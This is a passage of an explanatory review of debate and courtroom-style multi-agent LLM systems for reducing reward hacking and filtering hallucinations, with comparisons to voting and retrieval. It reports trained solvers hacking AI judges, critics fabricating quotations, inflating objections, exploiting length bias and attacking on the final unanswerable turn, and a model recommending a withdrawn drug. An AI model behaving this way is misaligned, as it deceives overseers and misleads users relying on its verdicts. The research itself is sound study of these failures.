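This share is uncertain. If debate's peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, and the other two figures stayed the same, the share would be 23%. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison also uses only four debate runs, three runs without a critic and one run with correct answers.

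Holding accuracy near the peak is probably more useful than the extra two points. The researchers could find the peak only because they had the correct answers. A developer without those answers would see the reward still rising and keep training a solver that was getting worse.

Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the solver hacked the judge faster. When the solver had to set out its work in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

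Tricks also seem to carry over between problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the solver that learned from correct answers did much worse on new problems than on practised ones. The gap grew far less for the solver that learned from the judge's votes. They attribute this to the judge making similar mistakes on many questions, while each mathematical method helps with only some. A model could therefore learn tricks from a few problems where the judge is easy to fool, then use them everywhere.

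### An honest prompt and a dishonest reward

The researchers tried two prompts for the critic. The "Honest Broker" prompt told it to identify one decisive error if the solution was wrong and to confirm the solution if it was right. The "Incentive-Aligned" prompt told it to give the strongest evidence against the solution. If it found no error, it was to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking, without suggesting that the solution was correct.

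After training, the two prompts produced the same behaviour. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because the reward favoured objecting. A critic that confirms a correct solution gets nothing if all eight votes go to the solver, but one that raises a doubtful objection and wins two votes gets 0.25.

Some of the trained critic's objections were good. In one debate, the solver calculated a minimum at a value that the problem's variables could never reach. The critic explained the error in fewer than 100 words, and the judge correctly rejected the answer. Other objections were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority. The critic also claimed that a correct solution about logarithms contradicted itself, but the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

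### What happened without a word limit

These results depended on keeping the critiques short. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. The solver's accuracy collapsed, probably because it got almost no reward whether its solution was right or wrong, so the reward no longer favoured right answers.

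The researchers therefore capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and penalised every word over the limit. The critic could still reason in private at any length. At 150 words it became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, though the solver's accuracy remained stable. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes critiques full of bold type and capital letters, in which the critic demanded that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

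They also point out that the critic has a built-in advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the solver has to write something that will survive any objection the critic might raise.

A word limit also restricts honest critics. A prosecutor can easily point out in 150 words that a cited case does not exist, but it may not have room to explain why two assumptions 20 pages apart in an engineering report conflict. If it leaves out a step, the judge may not follow the objection and may accept a false claim. The researchers acknowledge this drawback and would prefer another way to balance the two sides, or a judge that isn't swayed by long arguments.

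### A weaker judge and hostile instructions

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the solver hacked this judge even faster. A critique helped, and letting the solver rebut it helped more. With both, the solver's accuracy nearly matched what it had reached with the normal judge and a critique alone. The rebuttal gave no advantage with the normal judge, whose verdicts stayed reliable without it.

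Better training did not improve the advocates' arguments. Before the weakened judge, the critic routinely made up quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. The solver's rebuttals used bold type, capital letters and accusations. The judge still focused more on the mathematics when there was a rebuttal, perhaps because it could compare two specific accounts of the same step.

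In another test, the researchers told the solver to give a wrong answer and hide the error. At first it obeyed, sometimes clumsily. One solution included "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, it began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly, reaching about the same peak accuracy as before. This happened with and without a critic, although accuracy held up better with one.

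The researchers suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. They call this a mild test, and a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct. Training also did not stop all dishonesty. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors, and the judge kept believing it, though the solver still improved.

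### More right answers, worse verdicts

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses a separate 2026 experiment that had a similar design but a less reassuring result. The debaters ran on Qwen3-30B, an open Chinese model, and the weaker judge was Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from MATH, an easier collection of competition questions. During training, the solver's accuracy rose to a level between that of a solver trained without a critic and that of one trained on correct answers. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution first and attack it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

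Accuracy can rise while verdicts get worse because training compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose a correct solution gets two of eight votes and a wrong one gets none. The judge rejects both, but the correct one still gets a higher reward, so training favours it.

The team that trained Qwen3-30B blames the spurious objections on the rules of the debate, which reward the critic for every rejection, deserved or not, and let it speak last. The DeepMind researchers blame them on how easy that team's problems were. Qwen3-30B could already solve and check most of those problems, so the team had to handicap it by limiting each piece of text it wrote to 768 tokens. DeepMind's own problems left both the solver and the critic with something to learn.

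Neither explanation seems sufficient, because DeepMind's critic also spoke last and was rewarded for undeserved rejections, yet the judge's verdicts remained accurate. Length may account for some of the difference. DeepMind capped its critiques at 150 words, while 768 tokens is several hundred words, and without a cap DeepMind's critic also came to dominate on the harder problems. The Qwen3-30B results also come from a single run of each version.

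### Choosing the most damaging critique

Training runs are expensive, so in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment tested a substitute. It generated many arguments and kept the ones the judge favoured, which imitates some of the pressure of training without changing any weights. The test used 28 problems, made up of programming tasks, grid puzzles and formal proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, was the judge and estimated the probability that each solution was correct.

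On the programming tasks, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered their accuracy. Adding a critique reversed this, but the most damaging of ten critiques worked hardly any better than an ordinary one. Rebuttals helped with programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs, and choosing the most persuasive ones again made little difference.

In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while selecting the strongest critique had little effect except on programming tasks with a rebuttal. This suggests that a filter would work better if it asked a prosecutor for several independent objections and averaged the judge's scores than if it looked for the most persuasive objection.

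In one published example, a critique that contained a wrong answer persuaded the judge that a program was incorrect. The program had to calculate how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a branching network. A weaker critique included no case in which the program failed, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. The stronger critique used a network with two points attached to a centre, and gave the right answer as 4 and the program's as 6. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The program was indeed wrong, but the right answer for that network is 5. The first move from the centre reaches one outer point, and each two-move trip back through the centre has an even chance of reaching the other, which adds four moves on average.

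Arcadia's result seems to conflict with DeepMind's preliminary runs, in which a frozen critic did no better than no critic. The difference may come from the method. Arcadia's selection method can choose only among solutions that the model already writes fairly often, and it treats each problem separately. Reinforcement learning can gradually build up a rare trick and apply it to every problem, and a solver that faces the same critic for thousands of rounds has time to learn what the critic overlooks. Arcadia acknowledges that its method cannot detect tricks that spread from one problem to another, and that its sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from stronger critiques.

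### Learning to quote the source

An older experiment came closer to checking factual claims. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about short stories that the judge could not read. One debater was assigned the right answer and the other a wrong one, and both could show the judge verified quotations from the story. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts, partly because the original model agreed with a lone adviser 72% of the time.

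The debaters were trained with a method called direct preference optimisation. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued from both. Training then made the model more likely to write the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the starting version. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, although the debaters were not trained to make the judge accurate. Training a lone adviser to persuade the judge brought no such improvement.

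The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had at the start. The advisers seem to have quoted less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated their first. Versions of the debater that won more often with this judge also tended to win more often with another, GPT-4o. The correlation between the two win rates was 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the advisers. This suggests that the debaters had learned generally useful ways of arguing, while the advisers had learned the first judge's quirks. However, both judges were OpenAI models, so a bias they shared could also explain the debaters' higher correlation.

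Arnesen and colleagues also tested which part of a debate helped, averaging the results over different stages of training.

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser, right half the time | 68% |
| An adviser for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Both advisers together, neither answering the other | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Most of the gain came from hearing a case for each answer. Replies added little, since verdicts were equally accurate when each side had only one turn and neither could reply. A filter limited to two short speeches per claim might therefore lose little accuracy on questions of this kind, as long as both sides quote the source.

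### Training a prosecutor for factual claims

In DeepMind's experiments, a judge that doubted a step in a solution could redo it. But a claim about a court case depends on records the judge may not have, which gives a trained advocate more room to invent. The critic that faced the weakened judge made up quotations even though the judge could see the source text. A builder could have a program compare every quotation with the source and reduce the advocate's reward for each false one, much as DeepMind penalised extra words. That would not catch a genuine quotation used misleadingly.

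Training a solver and filtering its claims also require different things from the critic. The DeepMind researchers discard the critic after training, so users see only the solver's first answer. They accept a critic that lies if it makes the solver more accurate. Their results therefore support using debate to train the model that writes the claims, but are much weaker evidence for keeping the trained critic as a prosecutor. Suppose a critic persuades the judge to reject all the false claims and 60% of the true ones. It could still be useful in training, because true claims would be rewarded more often than false ones. But in a filter checking 900 true claims, it would remove 540 of them.

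One alternative is to reward the prosecutor when the judge reaches the right verdict, which requires claims already known to be true or false. The DeepMind researchers tried this with mathematics, but the critic improved only slowly, possibly because the judge was too inconsistent or changed its verdict too rarely. A critic rewarded for its own verdicts learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. Elasky and colleagues had found that an untrained critic helps only if it is better than the judge at recognising errors and the judge checks its criticisms. Training may make the critic better at recognising errors, but the checking depends on the judge, which these methods do not train.

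Many factual claims cannot be checked against a known answer, and the DeepMind researchers expect judges to have more trouble spotting persuasive falsehoods in these claims than in mathematics. For such tasks, they suggest training smaller models and measuring their progress with a stronger judge that is not used in training. But if that judge shares a weakness with the one used in training, an advocate that learns to exploit it will appear to be getting more accurate.

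## What courtroom systems achieve in real decisions, against cheaper checks

Most courtroom systems use untrained advocates. Builders have tried these systems on decisions about reoffending, criminal guilt, chatbot answers, medicines and company documents. Of five such systems, builders counted unsafe or false statements directly only for the one on medicines. For the other four, they measured whether the final decision matched a real outcome or a person's opinion. A system can do well on that measure even if its advocates invent evidence.

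### Predicting who will be arrested again

Chun, Elkins and Lee (2026), in *AgenticSimLaw*, used a trial to predict whether a young offender in the United States would be arrested again within three years. Their data came from a national survey and described 1,412 people by 27 facts each, such as education, family, drug use and criminal history. They ran 100 trials with each of 16 small open models. The prosecutor argued that the person would reoffend and the defence that the person would not. Before each speech, the advocate wrote a private plan. The trial went as follows:

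1. The prosecutor opens with the risk factors, and the defence answers with the facts in the person's favour.
2. The judge privately records a prediction, a confidence from 0 to 100% and its reasons.
3. Each advocate rebuts the other, and the judge updates its record.
4. Each advocate makes a closing speech. The judge updates its record a last time and announces a verdict with reasons.

The log includes every speech, plan and update, so a reader can find the stage where the judge changed its prediction. In some records, the judge weighs a strong family background against a history of drug use.

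The trial hardly changed accuracy. The best model was right 76% of the time after a trial, and the best with a plain prompt for an immediate prediction was right 77% of the time. The six models with published results for both methods averaged 72.5% with a trial and 71.7% without. Predicting "no" for everyone would be right 72% of the time, because only 28% of the people were arrested again. Claude Haiku 3.5 did this when asked to reason step by step, and scored 71%. A random forest, a conventional statistical method, reached 76%.

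Chun and colleagues put more weight on stability. F1, which penalises a model that never finds a reoffender, varied half as much between models after a trial (a standard deviation of 0.04 instead of 0.08). That could help someone who has to pick a model without testing it, but it does not show that a model would reach the same verdict twice on the same case. In their figures for the six models with both results, accuracy and F1 were less closely correlated with the trial (about 0.30) than with the plain prompt (about 0.92), although they claim the opposite.

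Each trial used about 9,100 tokens, 11 to 14 times as many as one model used when asked to reason step by step. Chun and colleagues offer the system as a research tool and say nobody should use it for sentencing or parole.

### A defence lawyer against a lean towards guilt

Written judgments usually set out the facts as the prosecution sees them, so a model that predicts verdicts from those facts tends to predict guilty verdicts. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, by Jaehoon Jeong and Jay-Yoon Lee, adds a defence lawyer to counter this bias. It has no prosecutor because the description of the facts already makes the prosecution's case. In a hallucination filter, this defence lawyer would count as the prosecutor because it attacks a conclusion the model has already reached.

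One model plays both judge and lawyer. The judge asks whether the act meets the definition of a crime, then whether something such as self-defence justified it, and then whether the defendant was responsible for it. On each question, the judge makes a first finding, the lawyer may dispute it, and the judge decides again. An acquittal on any question ends the trial.

In one real case, a man who had lost money at cards came back with a knife and stabbed the defendant. The defendant pinned him down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes, until the police arrived, and the man died. The judge first found the force unjustified, reasoning that the danger had ended once somebody took the knife away. The lawyer pointed out that the attacker was still struggling and threatening to kill, and that the defendant had called the police twice. The judge then accepted self-defence.

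Jeong and Lee tested the system on 3,412 South Korean judgments, 2,121 of them acquittals. The table shows the results for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The last column follows from the two error rates and the number of cases of each kind.

| Method | Acquitted people predicted guilty | Convicted people predicted not guilty | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same three questions, no lawyer | 84.5% | 10.0% | 43.7% |
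| Generic critic | 86.3% | 2.9% | 45.3% |
| Multi-agent debate | 43.0% | 5.3% | 71.3% |
| With the lawyer | 16.7% | 31.3% | 77.8% |

The lawyer's advantage over ordinary debate depends on the unusual share of acquittals. If 950 of 1,000 defendants were guilty and the error rates stayed the same, the lawyer would reduce wrongful convictions from about 21 to 8 but raise wrongful acquittals from about 51 to 297. Jeong and Lee accept such a trade because a court can correct a false acquittal more easily than a false conviction, but a builder who wants to remove false statements from a report might not.

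The results also vary greatly with the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the lawyer raised the share of acquitted people predicted guilty from 36.7% to 46.4%. With GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model, it fell slightly, from 59.7% to 58.5%.

Jeong and Lee describe the lawyer as a counterweight that moves the line between guilt and innocence, and one of their tests on Chinese cases supports this. Adding the lawyer cut false convictions from 38.8% to 23.2% but raised false acquittals from 2.0% to 21.6%, so the average of the two error rates got slightly worse. On a second set of Chinese cases, both rates fell. When they replaced the lawyer with a critic that only checked the reasoning, false convictions on the first set rose to 56.4%, which was worse than having no critic. When they added the lawyer to a model already trained to recognise innocence, it acquitted 99.6% of the guilty. How strongly a prosecutor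 agent should argue therefore depends on whether the judge already tends to convict or acquit.

The main results concern verdicts rather than hallucinations, but police investigators also rated the arguments for 50 cases and marked down any claim they could not trace to the stated facts. The lawyer scored 4.86 out of 5 on this measure, compared with 3.64 for the agents in the ordinary debate.

### Advocates or jurors

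Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, used a courtroom to decide which of two chatbot answers is better. In the version that costs less to run, three advocates for each answer write their arguments at the same time, a judge scores the combined case for each answer, and five jurors vote. The jurors have personas, such as a retired ethics professor or a social worker, but all run on the same model. In the longer version, one advocate for each answer argues for up to five rounds, and the debate stops early if the judge's scores settle or the token budget runs out.

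On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations, a single GPT-4 Turbo judge agreed with people 72.5% of the time and used about 850 tokens. The shorter courtroom debate agreed with people 85.1% of the time using 3,050 tokens, and the longer one 86.3% using 4,650. Stopping early used 40% fewer tokens than always holding five rounds, and continuing settled debates changed only 6% of the verdicts.

Most of this gain seems to come from the jury. Harrasse and colleagues varied the number of jurors and the personas in the cheaper version:

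| Jury | Agreement with people | Same verdict when the answers swap places |
|---|---|---|
| One juror | 72.5% | 81.7% |
| One juror with a persona | 74.8% | 83.2% |
| Five jurors | 81.3% | 90.1% |
| Five jurors with personas | 85.1% | 94.8% |

One juror without a persona scored the same as the plain judge. If that juror read the advocates' arguments, as the design implies, the arguments did not improve its agreement with people. The obvious missing comparison is five jurors voting without advocates.

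The personas raised agreement by 5.7 points on matters of taste and values, but by only 0.5 points on coding, mathematics and factual questions, which matter more for a hallucination filter. D3's scores measure agreement with human preferences, and people can prefer an answer that contains a false statement.

### An auditor for withdrawn drugs

*Trust but Verify* (Osama, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) measured something much closer to hallucination. The researchers wrote 103 multiple-choice treatment questions whose textbook answer is a drug that regulators have since withdrawn, banned or given their strongest safety warning. One such drug is rofecoxib, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because of heart risks.

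A clinical agent recommends one of the four options, and another agent extracts the drug's name and the condition. An auditor then searches the web for bans and safety alerts. If the auditor finds the drug unsafe, it sends the reason back to the clinical agent, which tries again up to three times before refusing to recommend anything. The auditor acts as both prosecutor and judge, and no agent defends the drug.

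Five open models chose the outdated drug for 77–97% of the questions without the auditor and 26–34% with it. Osama and colleagues emphasise a broader error rate, which fell from 90–99% to 36–41%. That rate apparently also counts many answers that named another option, because one model had an error rate of 94% but named the outdated drug in only 77% of its answers.

This is a large improvement, but an auditor that blocked every drug would have scored perfectly. None of the questions included a drug that was safe to recommend, so the test doesn't measure how often the auditor would block a useful prescription. Doctors can still prescribe many drugs that carry the strongest warning, so some of the recommendations counted as errors may have been defensible.

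It is also unclear how much the separate auditor matters, because it could search the web and the plain models couldn't. Osama and colleagues give a few examples of commercial chatbots with web access making the same mistake. In one, GPT-5.3 acknowledged that a drug had been withdrawn and recommended it anyway. A separate agent with only one question to answer might have caught the error, but testing this properly would require giving the clinical agent the auditor's search results on all 103 questions.

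### Screening cases out before a trial

*LLM-as-a-Courtroom*, the company Falconer's account of its own product, describes a courtroom that decides whether a change to a program has made a document out of date. The prosecutor argues that the document needs correcting, the defence disputes it, five jurors vote, and a judge decides and drafts the correction.

The most useful part of Falconer's design is the filtering before the trial. Falconer reports that the system filtered out 65% of program changes before any review. Of the changes it then flagged, it filtered out 95% before they reached the court. The court dismissed 63% of its cases. At those rates, 1,000 changes would produce about 18 trials and six or seven proposed corrections. The company says the system was right 83% of the time when it put a correction to a person. Falconer does not report how many outdated documents the system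 missed or compare it with a single model, and it did not measure hallucinations.

Falconer also has a rule for evidence that takes little compute to check. The prosecutor must quote the exact lines from the program and the document, and the system rejects the exhibit if either line does not exist.

### The same budget spent on votes

Courtroom systems usually make many more model calls than the single model they are compared with. A fairer test gives the single model the same number of calls and takes a majority vote over its answers (self-consistency). *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which debate did not reliably beat voting and depended more on its settings. It also describes a comparison that capped the number of reasoning tokens. On questions that required several facts, a single call performed better than, or about as well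 as, the best of five multi-agent designs. The multi-agent designs caught up only when the experimenters heavily corrupted the source text.

Most of these experiments tested cooperative debate, with no assigned sides. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), majority voting raised the average accuracy of the small model Qwen2.5-7B across seven benchmarks from 72.1% to 76.9%, and voting accounted for most of the gain usually credited to debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that three small models debating for three rounds beat one model by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three benchmarks. The advantage disappeared when debate was compared with a majority vote over nine independent answers, and voting won by 2.3 points on common-sense questions. *The Cost of Consensus* found that a model revising its own answer alone did at least as well as debate on a set of hard exam questions.

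Debate sometimes beats a vote that uses the same number of model calls. *MADIAVE* (2025) had GPT-4o work out product attributes that a listing implies but does not state. Two agents debating for five rounds, ten calls in all, were right 87.9% of the time, slightly more than the 86.7% for a vote across ten calls.

*VeRA* (2026) reports a larger gain on a task that closely resembles filtering. The system had to accept or reject 195 proposed answers to 58 reasoning problems, and 58 of the answers were correct. A single GPT-5.2 judge accepted an average of 24.7 wrong answers per run and rejected 27.7 correct ones. Debate reduced these averages to 3.0 and 21.0. Both kinds of error fell, so the system had not simply become stricter. But debate used up to 25 calls for each answer and the judge used one, so the exchange of arguments may explain only part of the gain. The natural comparison would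 have been a vote among 25 independent judgments.

For fact-checking, *Debating Truth* (2025) reports that two opposing debaters and a moderator beat both single-agent and multi-agent systems on AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims. The method includes extra training for the moderator on artificial debates, which a plain judge would not have had. In tests of PROClaim, one of the advocates answering alone from retrieved documents did at least as well as the full trial.

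### Medical questions with a vote before and after discussion

One of the most detailed comparisons, *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026), used medical exam questions. Three agents with specialist roles answered separately, read a joint report of their analyses and then answered again. They did not take opposing sides. The paper compared this process, which took nine calls, with a vote over five answers from one model.

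On American licensing questions, the vote was more accurate than consultation for all three models tested. Qwen3-32B scored 86.3% with the vote and 83.3% with consultation, even though consultation used about 1.5 times as many tokens. On Vietnamese questions, the two methods were about equally accurate.

Consultation also removed disagreement that had been a reasonable clue that an answer might be wrong. After reading the report, the agents nearly always agreed, whether or not they were right. When they ended up unanimous on the American questions, they were correct 81–94% of the time if they had agreed from the start, but only 58–63% of the time if they had first split two to one. When one agent had the correct answer and the other two shared a wrong one, it switched to theirs 59–72% of the time.

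Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend using the first votes to decide which answers a clinician should check. With Qwen3-32B, the error rate on the American questions was 16.7%. Sending the least certain fifth to a clinician would leave an error rate of 10.2% among the rest if certainty were measured from the first votes, and 15.5% if it were measured from the later ones.

A courtroom panel can apply the same idea by having each judge record a verdict before hearing the advocates. This requires extra model calls, but it also measures whether the debate improved the verdicts.

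### Looking up the source

Voting cannot supply a fact that the model lacks, and a model that treats an invented court case as real may vote for it every time. Searching a database settles whether the case exists with less work, as the lawyers who looked for *Vlad v Romania* found.

*CLAIMGATE* (2026) tests a system that checks spoken legal and clinical claims against a fixed collection of authoritative rules, without any advocates. It labels each claim supported, contradicted or not covered. On 141 test claims, the full system made five serious errors, while the same model working from memory made 20. The system also treats a wrong verdict as worse than no verdict, so the retrieved rules may not explain the whole improvement.

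Software can confirm that a cited case, paper or quotation exists, but checking whether it supports the claim requires reading. The obvious first attempt is one model call with the relevant passage. A single critique takes more compute than that but less than a full debate, and in Elasky and colleagues' experiments it worked about as well as the debate. A trial can therefore be reserved for claims whose sources conflict, or where a passage supports the claim only under one reading.

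### What one trial in twenty costs

PROClaim used about 210,900 tokens per claim, compared with about 18,900 for the plain debate that Chowdhury and colleagues tested it against. Suppose a designer has 1,000 claims to check, a single model call with retrieved documents uses 6,000 tokens (an invented figure), and one claim in twenty goes on to a full trial.

| Arrangement | Tokens for 1,000 claims | Share of the cost of trying every claim |
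|---|---|---|
| Full trial for every claim | 210.9 million | 100% |
| Plain debate for every claim | 18.9 million | 9.0% |
| Plain debate for every claim, then 50 full trials | 29.4 million | 14.0% |
| Single check for every claim, then 50 full trials | 16.5 million | 7.8% |
| Single check only | 6.0 million | 2.8% |

In general, if the first check costs c tokens, a trial costs t and a share f of claims goes to trial, then

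average cost per claim = c + f × t

With c = 6,000, f = 0.05 and t = 210,900, the average is 16,545 tokens. The 50 trials still account for nearly two-thirds of the total, so a first check that used fewer tokens would save little more. Halving the number of trials would save another 5.3 million tokens.

Whether the saving matters depends on the use. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a full trial costs about 21 cents. A law firm checking the 30 claims in a court filing would pay about $6 to put them all through a trial, which is trivial compared with the cost of a lawyer's time. A chatbot company checking a million claims a day would pay about $211,000 a day, or $16,500 if only one claim in twenty went to trial.

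### Choosing which claims to try

Selective trials save money by skipping most claims, so errors in those claims remain. Systems usually send a claim to trial when the first votes disagree. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-32B on the American questions, the three first votes were unanimous for 81.2% of questions. The majority was wrong on 15.9% of all questions, including 8.2% where all three votes agreed on the wrong answer. A system that held trials only after a split vote would therefore never examine about half of the errors.

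Even on the questions that the votes singled out, discussion achieved little. Nguyen and colleagues took five answers to each question and used discussion only when fewer than four agreed. This sent 5–29% of the American questions to discussion and was 1.2 to 4.2 points more accurate than discussing all of them. But it was no more accurate than using the five-answer vote for every question. The only clear gain over the vote was two points, for the weakest model on the Vietnamese questions.

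*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in using three votes to decide whether to hold a debate. The votes helped to find questions where a debate would do no harm, but not questions where it would help. On average, debate was only slightly better than voting, because its wins and losses largely cancelled out.

Designers can also use other signals to choose which claims go to trial. *CLAIR-Fin* assigns opposing counsel only to the financial claims it escalates. The attacking agent looks for six kinds of fault, including wrong numbers, confused financial years, missing citations and overstated causes, and the system allows at most two rebuttals. A filter could also send to trial every claim, such as a drug dose, that exceeds a set level of possible harm, however confident the first check was. Sending a small random sample of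 the remaining claims to trial would let the designer estimate how many errors the first check misses.

### What a reviewer can learn from the transcript

A person who has to approve a decision may want the record of a trial even if the trial was no more accurate than a vote. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that a debate preserves the opposing case. The record also helps reviewers find errors. In one of Chun and colleagues' trials, for example, a reviewer could see that the judge changed its prediction after a speech about drug use, and then check whether the speech got the facts right.

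Researchers have used such logs to find problems that are not visible in the final answer. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) searches the records of medical systems for invented facts, unresolved conflicts, and correct minority views that are missing from the summary. A reviewer who reads only the last agent's summary would miss those views, so the summary should state any remaining disagreement. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) reports that explicit notices of deadlock helped people judge how far to trust a system, but the study had only 33 participants and did not separate experts from non-experts.

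There is reason to doubt that a transcript shows the real grounds for a verdict. Chun and colleagues found that the models' stated confidence did not correlate with accuracy, and they advise readers to treat the transcripts as plausible explanations rather than faithful ones. The judge's private record has the same problem because the model generates that text too. Jurors in D3 referred to the debate in 94% of their written reasons, which makes the reasons easy to follow, but a juror can cite an argument that had no influence on its vote.

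In Jeong and Lee's system, some verdicts contradicted the judge's written reasoning. With Qwen2.5-7B, the system wrongly acquitted 404 convicted people, 370 of them because the judge answered "no" to the question of whether the act met the definition of a crime. In roughly 68% of those 370 cases, the judge had just written that the act did meet it. A program or a second model could catch many such contradictions by comparing the reasons with the verdict. It would not catch reasons that fit the verdict but played no part in producing it.

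A more direct test would remove the argument the judge called decisive and rerun the judging several times to allow for chance. If the verdict stayed the same and no other argument made the same point, the stated reason probably did not decide the case. Until a builder has run such tests, a reviewer can use the transcript as a list of things to check against the sources, but should not rely on it to explain the system's decision.
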